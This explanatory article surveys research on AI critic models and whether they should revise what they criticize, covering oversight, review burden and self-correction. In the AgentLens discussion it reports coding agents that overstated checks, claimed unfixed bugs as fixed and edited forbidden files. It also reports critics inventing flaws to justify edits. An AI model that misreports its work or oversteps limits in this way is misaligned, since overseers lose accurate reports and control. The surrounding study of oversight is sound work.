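# Should an AI critic be allowed to fix what it criticizes?

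## What a critic may be permitted to do

An AI critic is a language model that examines a piece of work, such as an essay, a proof or a computer program, and states what is wrong with it. The work often comes from another AI system, and sometimes from the critic itself. Critics are useful because people who train or use AI systems have to judge the output, and some of it is too long or too difficult for them to judge unaided. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to criticize summaries so that human evaluators would notice flaws they had missed. The same models could also use a critique to rewrite a summary. Anyone who builds such a system has to decide whether the critic should be allowed to revise the work as well as criticize it.

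A critic in a critique-only design reports flaws but cannot change the work, while one in a critique-and-revise design also rewrites the work it criticizes.

### Roles and a running example

The author is the model or person that produced the work. The critic examines it and describes its flaws. The reviser changes the work after a critique, and may be the author, the critic or a third model. The judge gives the verdict or score that decides whether the work is accepted, and can be a person, a model or a set of automatic tests. One model can fill several roles, as in self-refinement, where it criticizes and rewrites its own work in a loop.

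Suppose a user asks for a function that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the author writes this in Python:

```
def sum_to(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        total += i
    return total
```

Python's `range(1, n)` stops just before n, so `sum_to(4)` adds 1, 2 and 3 and returns 6, when the user wanted 10. Writing `range(1, n + 1)` fixes this off-by-one error.

### Five levels of permission

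| Permission | What the critic does | Who changes the code | Who approves the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Give a verdict | Answers "fails" | The author | The critic or another judge |
| 2. Describe the flaw | Adds that the loop leaves out n | The author | The critic or another judge |
| 3. Suggest a fix | Adds that the bound should be `n + 1` | The author | The critic or another judge |
| 4. Apply the fix | Edits the line | The critic | Another judge |
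| 5. Apply and approve | Edits the line and declares the function correct | The critic | The critic |

Working systems exist at every level. At level one, the simplest prompt that Jin and Chen (2026) used in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* let models answer only yes or no. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a level-two critic for scholarly drafts, which gives a score from 0 to 100 and names weaknesses but leaves all rewriting to a separate composer. The reviewer in *CoWriter* (2026), a writing assistant, works at level three and lists suggested fixes. The models of Saunders and colleagues worked at level four when they rewrote a summary to address their own critique. Automatic bug-fixing loops, like the ones that Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) studied in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, usually work at level five. The model looks for bugs, patches them, and looks again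 until it finds no more.

The levels rank a critic's power to edit, not its power to block. In *LoopSkill* (2026), a control system for coding agents, the reviewer may inspect the work and decide whether it goes forward, but may not edit it. The reviewer in *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) comments on a customer-service agent's steps after the agent has taken them, and names a better action where it sees a mistake. It can't block or undo anything. Both reviewers are critique-only, but the one in *LoopSkill* has far more influence over what reaches the user.

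### The case for letting the critic revise

One argument for letting a critic make fixes is that it can save people work. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers showing that review time per proposed code change rose 91% in teams that had adopted AI heavily. A critic that only reports flaws adds to the reviewing, because somebody has to understand each criticism, decide whether it is right and act on it. Explaining a bug can also take longer than fixing it, as it does for `sum_to`.

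A fix also provides evidence about whether the criticism was right. If the critic says that the loop stops one short, changes the bound, and `sum_to(4)` then returns 10, the criticism was very probably right. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *RealCritic*, a benchmark that grades a critique by whether it leads to a correct solution. They had people examine critiques from an older benchmark, which graded a critic only on whether its verdict was correct, and found that 26% of the critiques paired a correct verdict with a poor analysis.

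Whether a fix works is imperfect evidence of whether the criticism was right. A model can ignore its own critique and solve the problem afresh, which Tang and colleagues tried to prevent with a tuned prompt and a later check. A criticism can also be right even if the fix fails. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that models flag answers for revision but do not reliably fix them. In one test, two models corrected about 17% of their wrong answers, while a random second guess would have corrected 33%.

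A fix can also serve as evidence about whether a criticism is right, before anyone installs it. In a level-three arrangement, Jin and Chen ran each model's proposed fix beside the original code. They overturned the critic's rejection if the original passed the tests and the fix either changed nothing or broke something. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, this cut the average share of correct programs rejected from 54.8% to 16.3%, but it also let through slightly more buggy ones. A fix's value as evidence is a reason to ask the critic to write one, but not by itself a reason to let the critic apply it.

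### Three worries

**Self-justification.** One risk of letting a critic edit is that it may overstate flaws to justify its edits. Jin and Chen showed models the same correct HumanEval programs under three prompts. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of them when it only had to answer yes or no, 58.5% when it also had to explain, and 73.2% when it also had to fix anything it rejected. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 26.2% to 34.1% to 36.0%. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better at the last step, and most of GPT-4o's increase came with the request for an explanation rather than the request for a fix. Still, asking for fixes does seem to make some models find more to fix. Of the reasons the models gave for rejecting correct code, 13.2% were boundary errors that did not exist, so such a critic might well report the `sum_to` bug in the corrected version.

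A critic may also report only the flaws it can fix. For example, the user never said what `sum_to` should do with a negative number, and no edit can settle that because the answer depends on what the user wants. A critic that is scored on finished repairs therefore has an incentive to leave the question out. If it did, its silence alone would not prove that the incentive was the cause, since Saunders and colleagues suspected that their models could detect flaws they did not put into words, even when they had no repairs to make. Lastly, the self-attribution bias that Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured in *Self-Attribution Bias* suggests that the critic may judge its own edit too leniently afterwards.

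A critic asked to correct the bound might also rename the function, which would break every other program that calls `sum_to`. Such extra changes do most harm when the critic's report omits them. In *AgentLens* (2026), 13 of 32 reviews of coding agents' work found checks that the agent had overstated or that nobody could verify, including a bug reported as fixed with no matching change on record. Six found that the agent had broken explicit limits, for example by editing forbidden files. These agents were doing ordinary programming, not answering a critique, but a reviser writes the same kind of report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that successful work can come with an inaccurate account, so a passing test does not show that the report is accurate.

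Under a critique-only design, a later reader can compare the author's version, the criticism and the response to tell who was wrong. At level five, the reader has only the critic's word, so accountability is lost. If the rewritten `sum_to` miscounts an invoice, the author can fairly say that they didn't write the code and that only the critic approved it. LoopSkill guards against this by tying each review to one unchangeable version of the work. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should replace human inspection, concedes that an unsure human reviewer will typically say so, while a model may silently approve. It also grants that a model family that both writes and reviews code may miss the same faults in both roles.

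### Harm without the right to edit

A critic that cannot edit can still do harm, because the author may act on a false criticism. In *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025) told models that their answers looked wrong, without offering any evidence. After one round, GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 96.5% to 76.0%, even though it had been told to weigh the feedback and revise only when warranted. The accuracy of the reasoning model o4-mini fell much less, from 98% to 93%.

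Plausible bad advice can still mislead newer agents. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a misleading suggestion to software repair tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 90.0% to 75.5%, and GPT 5.5's fell from 80.5% to 64.0%. The suggestion came from a user, and a model may defer more to a user than to a critic.

False criticism is common enough to matter. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of them correct. The three strict reviewers, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6, rejected 41–58% of the correct code, while the other seven accepted 77–95% of the incorrect code. Some bad criticism goes against a choice that was the author's to make. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) describes a project whose author had decided to focus on one version of Python and leave graphics processors for later. The AI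 reviewer Codex recommended the opposite on both points.

### The arithmetic of revision

Whoever holds the pen, a revision can do two things to the score: turn wrong work into correct work, or correct work into wrong. Let *a* be the share of the author's work that is correct at the start. The repair rate *r* is the probability that a revision turns wrong work into correct work, and the damage rate *d* is the probability that it turns correct work into wrong work. After one pass, a share *a*(1 − *d*) was correct and stayed so, and a share (1 − *a*)*r* was wrong and became correct:

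accuracy after revision = *a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

Subtracting *a* gives the change, (1 − *a*)*r* − *ad*. It is positive only if

*a* < *r* / (*r* + *d*)

The same reviser can help a weaker author and harm a stronger one. Suppose a reviser repairs 30% of wrong work and damages 5% of correct work. If an author gets 80 of 100 tasks right, the reviser fixes 6 and breaks 4 on average, raising accuracy to 82%. If the author gets 90 right, it fixes 3 and breaks 4.5, lowering accuracy to 88.5%. The break-even point is an initial accuracy of 0.30/0.35, or about 86%.

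*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had already split accuracy in this way, and Reitich's *Correction and Corruption* (2026) shows how steeply the requirement rises with the author's accuracy. To break even, a reviser needs a repair rate 3 times its damage rate when the author is 75% accurate, and 19 times when the author is 95% accurate. A reviser that damages more than about 5% of correct work cannot help the 95% author even if it repairs every error. Real revisers can be worse than the invented one, and Wang-Lin and colleagues found some whose damage rate far exceeded their repair rate. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models reconsider their own answers with no new evidence, and accuracy fell in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

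A before-and-after score does not show the damage rate or the repair rate. Reitich discusses a published experiment in which GPT-4 reconsidered its answers to 200 grade-school math problems and went from 191 correct to 183. It could have damaged 8 answers and repaired none, or damaged 17 and repaired all 9 errors. In a second version, GPT-4 revised only the answers already known to be wrong, and the score rose to 195. The damage rate was zero by construction, so the break-even point was 100% and revision could not lower the score. An external check, meaning a test or other signal that does not come from the critic's own opinion, is valuable because it can keep the reviser from changing work that is already right.

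*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if both rates stay constant, repeated revision makes accuracy converge to *r*/(*r* + *d*), which is also the break-even point. With the invented rates, the 80% author rises to 82% and then 83.3%, while the 90% author falls to 88.5% and then 87.5%. Both approach about 86%. Constant rates are a strong assumption, since errors that survive several passes are probably harder to fix.

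### What a comparison isolates

The formula applies to both designs, so in principle one could measure *r* and *d* with the critic as reviser and again with the author as reviser, then compare. Published comparisons seldom isolate the effect of who revises. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested a separate critic that could run its own checks but not modify the work. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it raised average accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points, depending on the variant. Sending the author back to check its own work raised accuracy by 0.7 to 6.0 points. Extra computing does not explain the gap, because the critic used 1.13 to 1.25 times as much as the baseline, while the gates that rejected the author's first attempt used 1.60 to 1.76 times as much. But the critic was also a different model from the author, and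 it started without the conversation that had produced the work (though some variants showed it a record of the author's steps). No variant let the critic edit, so the results don't show whether editing would have undone the gain.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) offers a useful checklist for such cases, covering whether the reviewer sees the conversation behind the work, remembers earlier rounds, ranks below the author, is a different model, and knows the original request. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) varies one of these items by having the same model do a second review either in the same session or in a fresh one. The review in the fresh session did better in a test with planted errors in synthetic documents.

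A test of the permission itself would keep all of these the same, along with the computing budget, and change only who applies the fix. For `sum_to`, the author and the critic would each receive the same critique and use it to repair the code. This would still miss self-justification, which affects the critique before anyone edits the code, so the test would also need to compare critics that expect to make the repair with critics that don't.

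## Critics that only report flaws to people

In three large studies, people received an AI critic's advice and made the decisions themselves. Two are OpenAI studies of summaries and code, and the third took place at a scientific conference. None included a critic that could edit, so they can't settle which design is better. They do measure how much a critic achieves by commenting alone, and how much its comments burden the people who read them.

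### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues asked paid labelers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Each summary covered one aspect of a long story or article, such as its setting. Some labelers worked alone, while others also saw up to eight distinct critiques from a model, ranked by the model's predictions of how helpful they would be. Labelers could click on a critique to copy it into their own list and then change the wording, but they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied.

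The model that served as critic wrote some of the summaries. A labeler wrote others honestly and also wrote misleading versions with a flaw that was meant to be hard to spot. Labelers examined each of the three kinds with and without help, which made six conditions, and a different person took each one.

Labelers with help reported about 50% more flaws, regardless of who wrote the summary. On model-written summaries, they reported at least one flaw 78% of the time, compared with 54% without help, and gave an average quality rating of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but they also reported more major and critical ones.

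More complaints might only mean that the labelers believed the critic too readily. The misleading summaries made it possible to check this, because the people who planted the flaws knew what they were. Labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critic's help and 27% without it. The people who planted the flaws also judged 71% of the labelers' other criticisms valid when the labelers had help, and 73% when they didn't.

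The help barely changed the quality of a typical criticism, but it led labelers to write more criticisms, both valid and invalid. They produced 0.96 valid criticisms per summary with help and 0.62 without. Given the shares above, that implies roughly 0.39 invalid criticisms per summary with help and 0.23 without. Anyone repairing the summary would have more real flaws to work from, but also more false ones to weed out. Even with eight critiques on the screen, labelers missed the planted flaw more than half the time.

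The critiques added almost no time to the labelers' work. In an earlier round, labelers averaged 6.3 minutes and found 0.74 flaws per summary without critiques, 5.8 minutes and 1.06 flaws with four critiques, and 6.3 minutes and 1.31 flaws with eight. Nobody in the experiment had to fix the flaws, so these figures exclude the main burden of a critique-only design.

### Flaws that a critic detects but does not describe

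A critic that cannot edit can help only through its written critique. Suppose a model reads the buggy `sum_to` and assigns a 90% probability that it contains an error, but writes only that `total` is a vague name. A person reading this critique learns nothing about the bug in the loop. If the model were allowed to edit, it might fix the loop anyway, because models can rewrite work without criticizing it first.

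To measure this difference, Saunders and colleagues put three abilities on one scale:

- **Generation:** the model writes one answer.
- **Discrimination:** the model writes two answers and keeps the one that it rates as less likely to contain a flaw.
- **Critique:** the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges how severe the critiques are, and the answer with the milder critique stays. A critique that the person finds unhelpful counts as the mildest.

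People then compare the chosen answer with an ordinary one from the same model. A random choice wins half of these comparisons. A perfect choice wins 75%, because half of the time the ordinary answer is the chosen one, and a tie counts as half a win. The gap that matters for a critique-only design is

discriminator-critique gap = win rate with discrimination − win rate with critique

A positive gap suggests that the model can detect a bad answer but fails to explain why it is bad. The gap was positive on summaries and showed no sign of shrinking across five increasingly capable models. It was also positive on a type of logic puzzle, but negative on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions.

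Neither a positive nor a negative gap is easy to interpret. Critiques have an advantage in this test because the model can offer a criticism it has little confidence in and let the checker decide, which can make the gap negative. A positive gap might reflect something other than hidden knowledge of a flaw, such as the model recognizing the writing style of a labeler whose summaries tend to be poor.

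The gap matters more when the next model is trained on people's verdicts. If people reward every summary in which neither they nor the critic can point to a flaw, training will favor summaries whose flaws the critic cannot describe.

A more recent test suggests that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared for strong models. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to difficult problems, along with experts' descriptions of the errors in them. They asked models from 2024 and 2025 whether each solution was flawed and, if so, where it went wrong. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at naming the error. The best model on each set named the expert's error in 69% of the flawed science solutions, 80% of the medical ones and 87% of those in a set based on mathematical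 theorems.

Some of the misses probably reflect disagreement about where an error begins. When Recchia and colleagues showed OpenAI's o3 the correct science solution next to the flawed one, it still matched the expert's account of the first error only 79% of the time. Models did much worse on arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reason. The best model identified the flaw 40% of the time, and human experts did so 26% of the time. This suggests that a person or a second critic may often fail to notice when a critique is right by luck.

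### Bugs caught and bugs invented

OpenAI returned to the subject in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which describes CriticGPT, a code critic built from a model in the GPT-4 family. People's ratings help train ChatGPT, but the raters overlook bugs in the code it writes.

Training a critic is difficult if nobody knows what it should have found. The team therefore paid contractors to insert bugs into ChatGPT's code. In one example, a function returned a list of n separate empty lists, written `[[] for _ in range(n)]`. The contractor changed this to `[[]] * n`, which looks equivalent but repeats a single list n times, so a change to one entry changes them all. The contractor then described the bug as a reviewer would. The team also instructed contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

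The rest of the training went as follows:

1. The contractor ranked several model-written critiques of the sabotaged code, knowing which bug they ought to mention.
2. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.
4. When the finished critic examined a program, a search procedure produced 28 critiques and kept the one with the highest total of predicted quality + *λ* × number of passages criticized.

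The number *λ* controls how many problems the critic reports, and users can change it without retraining the critic. Critics trained only on code that had not been sabotaged did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time.

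The critic also invented more problems and made more trivial complaints than the humans did. McAleese and colleagues found that a critic that makes more claims is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. Raising *λ* increases both likelihoods. The team did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole process for each setting.

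Some contractors started with CriticGPT's comments and could delete, reword or add to them, though they mostly kept comments unchanged or deleted them. The resulting critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, a combination the model did not reach alone at any setting. If CriticGPT had been able to edit the code, some of the comments that people deleted might have become changes to working programs. Overall, though, raters preferred the critiques from these human-AI teams to those of unaided humans 60% of the time, which is no better than the 63% for CriticGPT alone.

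Filtering also takes up people's time. In another test, CriticGPT examined answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which involved no code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the help of the critique. In 24% of these cases, the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The comparison slightly favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers that it had picked out. In about three out of four cases where CriticGPT reported a problem, people spent time on a second review that didn't substantially lower the rating.

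McAleese and colleagues also looked for a discriminator-critique gap and found cases of the opposite, where critics described bugs that a discriminator missed. They trained discriminators to answer only whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

### Better lists and better verdicts

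Finding more flaws is useful only if it leads to better decisions, and there is weaker evidence that it does. Before their main experiment, Saunders and colleagues asked people to compare several answers, and measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five unaided people. Human-written critiques made a single evaluator significantly more accurate, but the model's critiques produced small gains that could have been noise.

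McAleese and colleagues used programming-contest problems with automatic tests, which gave them a firmer standard of correctness. Contractors saw two programs, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct program and could not run the code. The critiques did not help significantly. The team suspected that the setup was unfair to the critic because they had sampled many solutions to find programs that would fool people, but gave the critic only one attempt at each program. They also used an early version of the critic without the search procedure, so the result may be weak evidence about the critics of 2026.

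People's trust in the advice may be part of the difficulty. Several newer studies examined this with other kinds of AI help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They did much better than unaided people when the model was right, but not meaningfully better when it was wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) likewise found it hard to give useful help to judges who can see the output of an AI they know is usually right.

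*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways for an AI to help people check facts. Showing people only the evidence the AI had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's own verdict was correct, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Other forms of help led people to rely on the AI too much. If the same holds for critiques, a critic of `sum_to` should report that `sum_to(4)` returns 6, which anyone can check, and leave the verdict to the reader.

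### Advice that people could ignore

The largest trial of a critique-only design took place at ICLR 2025, a major AI conference that received 11,603 papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that criticized the reviews instead of the papers. It looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Only the human reviewer could revise the review.

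The agent consisted of five calls to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two wrote comments independently, a third merged them, a fourth removed those that were inaccurate or petty, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. Automatic tests then checked, among other things, that the comments were constructive and did more than repeat the review. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the agent posted its comments, which only the reviewer and the conference's program chairs could see. It posted once and did not reply.

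The team assigned papers at random so that about half of all reviews were selected to receive comments. Of those, 18,946 received them, and most of the others were already good enough to need none. Among reviewers who received comments, 26.6% changed their text, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The 26.6% leaves out the good reviews that received no comments, which could exaggerate the effect. But even if every selected review without comments went unchanged, the share among all selected reviews would be 22.4%, more than twice the control group's.

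Reviewers who changed their text after receiving comments added 80 words on average. Two AI researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar's summary on the conference's blog, presents this as an improvement in 89% of cases. But the sample included only reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the advice. The comparison shows that taking the advice usually made a review better, but it does not measure how much the average review improved.

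Effects on the rest of the process were small. Paper authors wrote replies that were 6% longer when the agent was due to comment on the review, and reviewers' answers to those replies were 5.5% longer. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly. Length alone does not establish whether the longer discussions were better.

Two published examples show why the reviewer's control mattered. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The agent pointed out that the paper reported results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. An agent allowed to edit might have deleted the question as already answered, because only the reviewer knew what it was meant to ask. Another reviewer complained that a paper covered too few visual tasks, and pasted in the agent's two suggested questions word for word. The AI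 in effect wrote part of that review, but the reviewer had read the wording and chosen to use it.

With reviewers in control, most of the advice had no effect. They adopted an estimated 17.7% of the agent's 69,836 comments, based on a model's comparison of the versions. Nearly three quarters of those who received comments left their reviews essentially unchanged. Reviewers who submitted close to the deadline were less likely to revise, and those who received fewer comments tended to adopt a larger share of them. The agent needed only about a minute and 50 cents per review, so much of the burden probably fell on the people who had to read its comments.

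Some of the unused advice was no loss. Good comments that busy people skipped and bad ones that they were right to reject lower an adoption rate equally. Thakkar and colleagues also allowed the agent to say a reviewer was mistaken only when it was certain and could quote the passage of the paper that proved it, so it rarely made such comments. Mostly it asked reviewers to be more specific, which is advice that is seldom wrong but easy to ignore.

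Newer systems review the papers themselves. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that authors and reviewers at the AAAI-26 conference found AI-written reviews useful and rated them above human ones for technical accuracy. They also complained that the AI misread some equations and tables, had trouble telling important problems from minor ones, and wrote too much. Contractors had to filter much the same faults out of CriticGPT's comments.

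A critic of this kind can also influence decisions it has no power to make. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small feasibility study in which four people read the same AI critique before rating work submitted to ICLR 2025. They rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to rule out chance, but a shared critique could plausibly make opinions more alike and so deprive a conference of independent judgments. The ICLR agent posed less of this risk because it never saw the reviewers' scores, did not suggest new criticisms of the paper, and commented only after each reviewer had submitted an opinion.

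## Revision with and without a written critique

A model that is allowed to edit can skip the critique. In direct revision, it reads the buggy `sum_to` and returns a corrected version without comment. If this works as well as criticizing first, the critique only adds an explanation of the change, which is useful only if it is accurate. Two 2022 experiments compared revision with and without a critique. Their models are long obsolete, but newer studies have run related tests on more recent ones.

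### Three ways to improve a summary

At OpenAI, Saunders and colleagues trained each model on human demonstrations of writing a summary, criticizing it and rewriting it, so one model could do all three. In one example, the original summary set a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the setting was a video game, and the revised summary placed the kingdom in Minecraft.

The team compared three procedures:

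- To revise from a critique, the model wrote several critiques of its summary and kept the one it rated most likely to be valid and helpful. It then rewrote the summary to address that critique.
- For direct revision, the model rewrote the summary several times without a critique and kept the version it rated least likely to contain a flaw.
- For fresh answers, the model set its first summary aside, wrote eight new ones, and again kept the one it rated least likely to contain a flaw.

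Best-of-N selection means generating N samples and keeping the one rated highest. Suppose a model writes three critiques of `sum_to`: that `total` is a vague name, that the function needs a comment, and that the loop leaves out n. If the model rates the third critique highest, the rewrite will start from the real bug. If the model writes only one critique, the rewrite might start from the vague name or the missing comment instead.

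The model could also decline to revise, by comparing each revision with the original summary and keeping the original if it seemed less likely to contain a flaw. This option lowers the damage rate, but it can discard a good repair.

Saunders and colleagues measured how often the result beat the model's original summary. Large models improved their summaries both with and without a written critique, while small models gained little or nothing either way. When the team removed the option to keep the original, small models did exceptionally badly at revising from a critique.

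Revising from a critique seemed to give better results than direct revision only when the model picked the best of several critiques, and choosing from more critiques seemed to help. But selection takes extra computing, so the fair comparison is with other methods that also select. Revising from a selected critique was about as good as picking the best of eight fresh answers, which took roughly the same computing. Picking the best of eight direct revisions was possibly better than either, but the results were noisy.

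Direct revision may have done well because the model ranked finished rewrites and could discard any that went wrong. A model that ranks critiques has to accept whatever rewrite follows. A system that writes critiques could also check the finished text.

### Critiques as a source of training data

Anthropic used critique-and-revise to make training data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. Instead, people wrote 16 principles, which the team called a constitution, and a few worked examples. One example begins with a user who wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi:

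1. A model trained only to be helpful agrees and recommends an app.
2. A preset instruction asks the model how its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes a critique, which says that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. Another preset instruction asks the model to remove all such content. The revised answer advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.
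4. The model criticizes and revises the new answer in the same way, for four rounds in all. Each round uses a principle drawn at random.
5. The team pairs the user's original request with the revised answers and trains a new model on these pairs. It mixes in ordinary helpful answers so that the new model stays useful.

The team did this for 182,831 requests, 42,496 of them written by people. The pairs in step 5 left out the critiques, so the new model learned to give the revised answer immediately, without the reasons for the revision. In a second stage, the team trained the model further by reinforcement learning, using an AI's judgments of which of two answers was less harmful.

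Bai and colleagues also tried skipping the critique and asking for a revision directly. They scored the results with a separate model trained on people's judgments of harm. Small models produced less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique first. For large models, the team wrote in the paper's text that critiques made no noticeable difference, but in a caption that revisions with critiques were always slightly better. Such a small difference is hard to interpret, especially as the team cautioned that high scores are less reliable.

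Critiques therefore helped small models in Anthropic's experiment, whereas small models in OpenAI's could not use them, perhaps because the tasks differed. Flaws in a summary can be subtle, and a weak model that misses one may write a bad critique and then make the summary worse. Instructions for hacking a network have an obvious flaw, and Anthropic's prompt told the model what kind of flaw to look for. The instruction to revise also named the kind of content to remove, which may be why large models did about as well without a critique.

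### Newer models and criminal law

In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated both training stages with Llama 3-8B, an open model less than a sixth the size of Anthropic's largest. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, but the model's average score on a conversation test also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46. The trained model sometimes repeated polite closing sentences over and over. Zhang traced this to the revised answers in the training data, many of which contained repeated emojis. Presumably no critique had asked for emojis, in which case the reviser made a change unrelated to any stated flaw and the next model learned from it.

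In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Phan (2025) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 90 harmful requests. To isolate the effect of critique and revision, they first suppressed each model's tendency to refuse. The two models based on Llama improved most. Critiques from Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 often missed the harm, and some critiques even suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often identified the problem but then added warnings instead of removing the harmful content.

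Qwen2.5 could still recognize harm in multiple-choice questions about illegal activities, scoring 82.1%. This resembles the gap Saunders and colleagues found between detecting a flaw and describing it. But suppressing the model's refusals had also lowered its score on a test of everyday moral judgment from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance, so the suppression may have caused some of its bad critiques.

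In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) replaced the constitution with the French penal code. A model first sorted each request into one of five themes, such as fraud or violence. The model under test then used the relevant articles to criticize its own answer and revised it once. For comparison, the team ran four rounds with Anthropic's method. The team did not train new models on the results. The table gives the share of answers to 1,000 adversarial requests that GPT-5 judged harmful.

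| Model | Original answer | After four rounds with the constitution | After one round with the penal code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |

A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found more harm remaining but ranked the methods in the same order. The legal method also took less than half as long. The law may not account for all of the difference in harm, because the instruction to revise was also stricter. It ruled out anything that might encourage harm, even in fiction, and fictional framing is a common way to get around a model's safeguards.

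These three studies show that critique-and-revise can make newer models less harmful. None of them tested direct revision, so they don't show how much of the improvement depends on the critique.

### Does the critique explain the edit?

Bai and colleagues read samples from their largest model and found that the critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers.

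If a good revision can follow a bad critique, that is convenient for training but a problem for accountability, because the critique is not a reliable record of why the text changed. Suppose a log contains a critique that `sum_to` mishandles negative numbers, followed by a revision that changes the bound to `n + 1`. The function now works, but the log records the wrong reason for the change. Such logs would mislead someone deciding whether to trust the critic with more authority.

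Bai and colleagues kept the critiques anyway because they thought critiques might make the model's reasoning more transparent and help models notice subtler harms. The comparison of harm scores did not test either idea. A written critique does let readers compare the complaint with the edit, and in the `sum_to` log the two don't match. When they do match, it is harder to tell whether the critique caused the edit. One way to find out is to change the critique and see whether the revision changes.

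*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) tests how feedback affects revision on writing tasks. Qwen3-8B made every revision from the same first drafts, which scored 72.33 on average, so only the feedback varied.

| Feedback given to the reviser | Average gain in score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| A generic critique | 1.01 |
| A trained critic's critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
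| The trained critic's critique of this draft | 2.78 |
| A critique of this draft from a larger, untrained critic | 1.49 |

The content of the critique mattered, since a critique of the draft being revised helped far more than one written for another draft. But the reviser achieved about a third of the largest gain with no critique at all. The largest gain came with a critic trained specifically to help this reviser. The larger critic, which had no such training, added only about half a point to what the reviser achieved alone. In a separate comparison, a judge model rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but these critiques did little to improve the revisions on average.

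Coding agents also improved their work after specific feedback. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 129 tasks reconstructed from real users' sessions, then had them revise their work using feedback on its weaknesses. Scores rose by an average of 10.05 percentage points across 19 combinations of model and agent software, and the largest gain was 19.28 points. The feedback was based on the same rubric used to grade the revised work, so part of the gain may have come from learning the grading criteria.

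Wrong feedback does not always spoil a revision. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet revise the instructions for a task after seeing how its answers compared with an answer key. On three sets of questions, deliberately wrong answer keys did not significantly reduce accuracy, though the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Melcer and colleagues think most of the gains came from general advice, such as to reason step by step, which helps whatever the feedback. A similar effect could explain why inaccurate critiques still led to less harmful answers in Anthropic's experiment.

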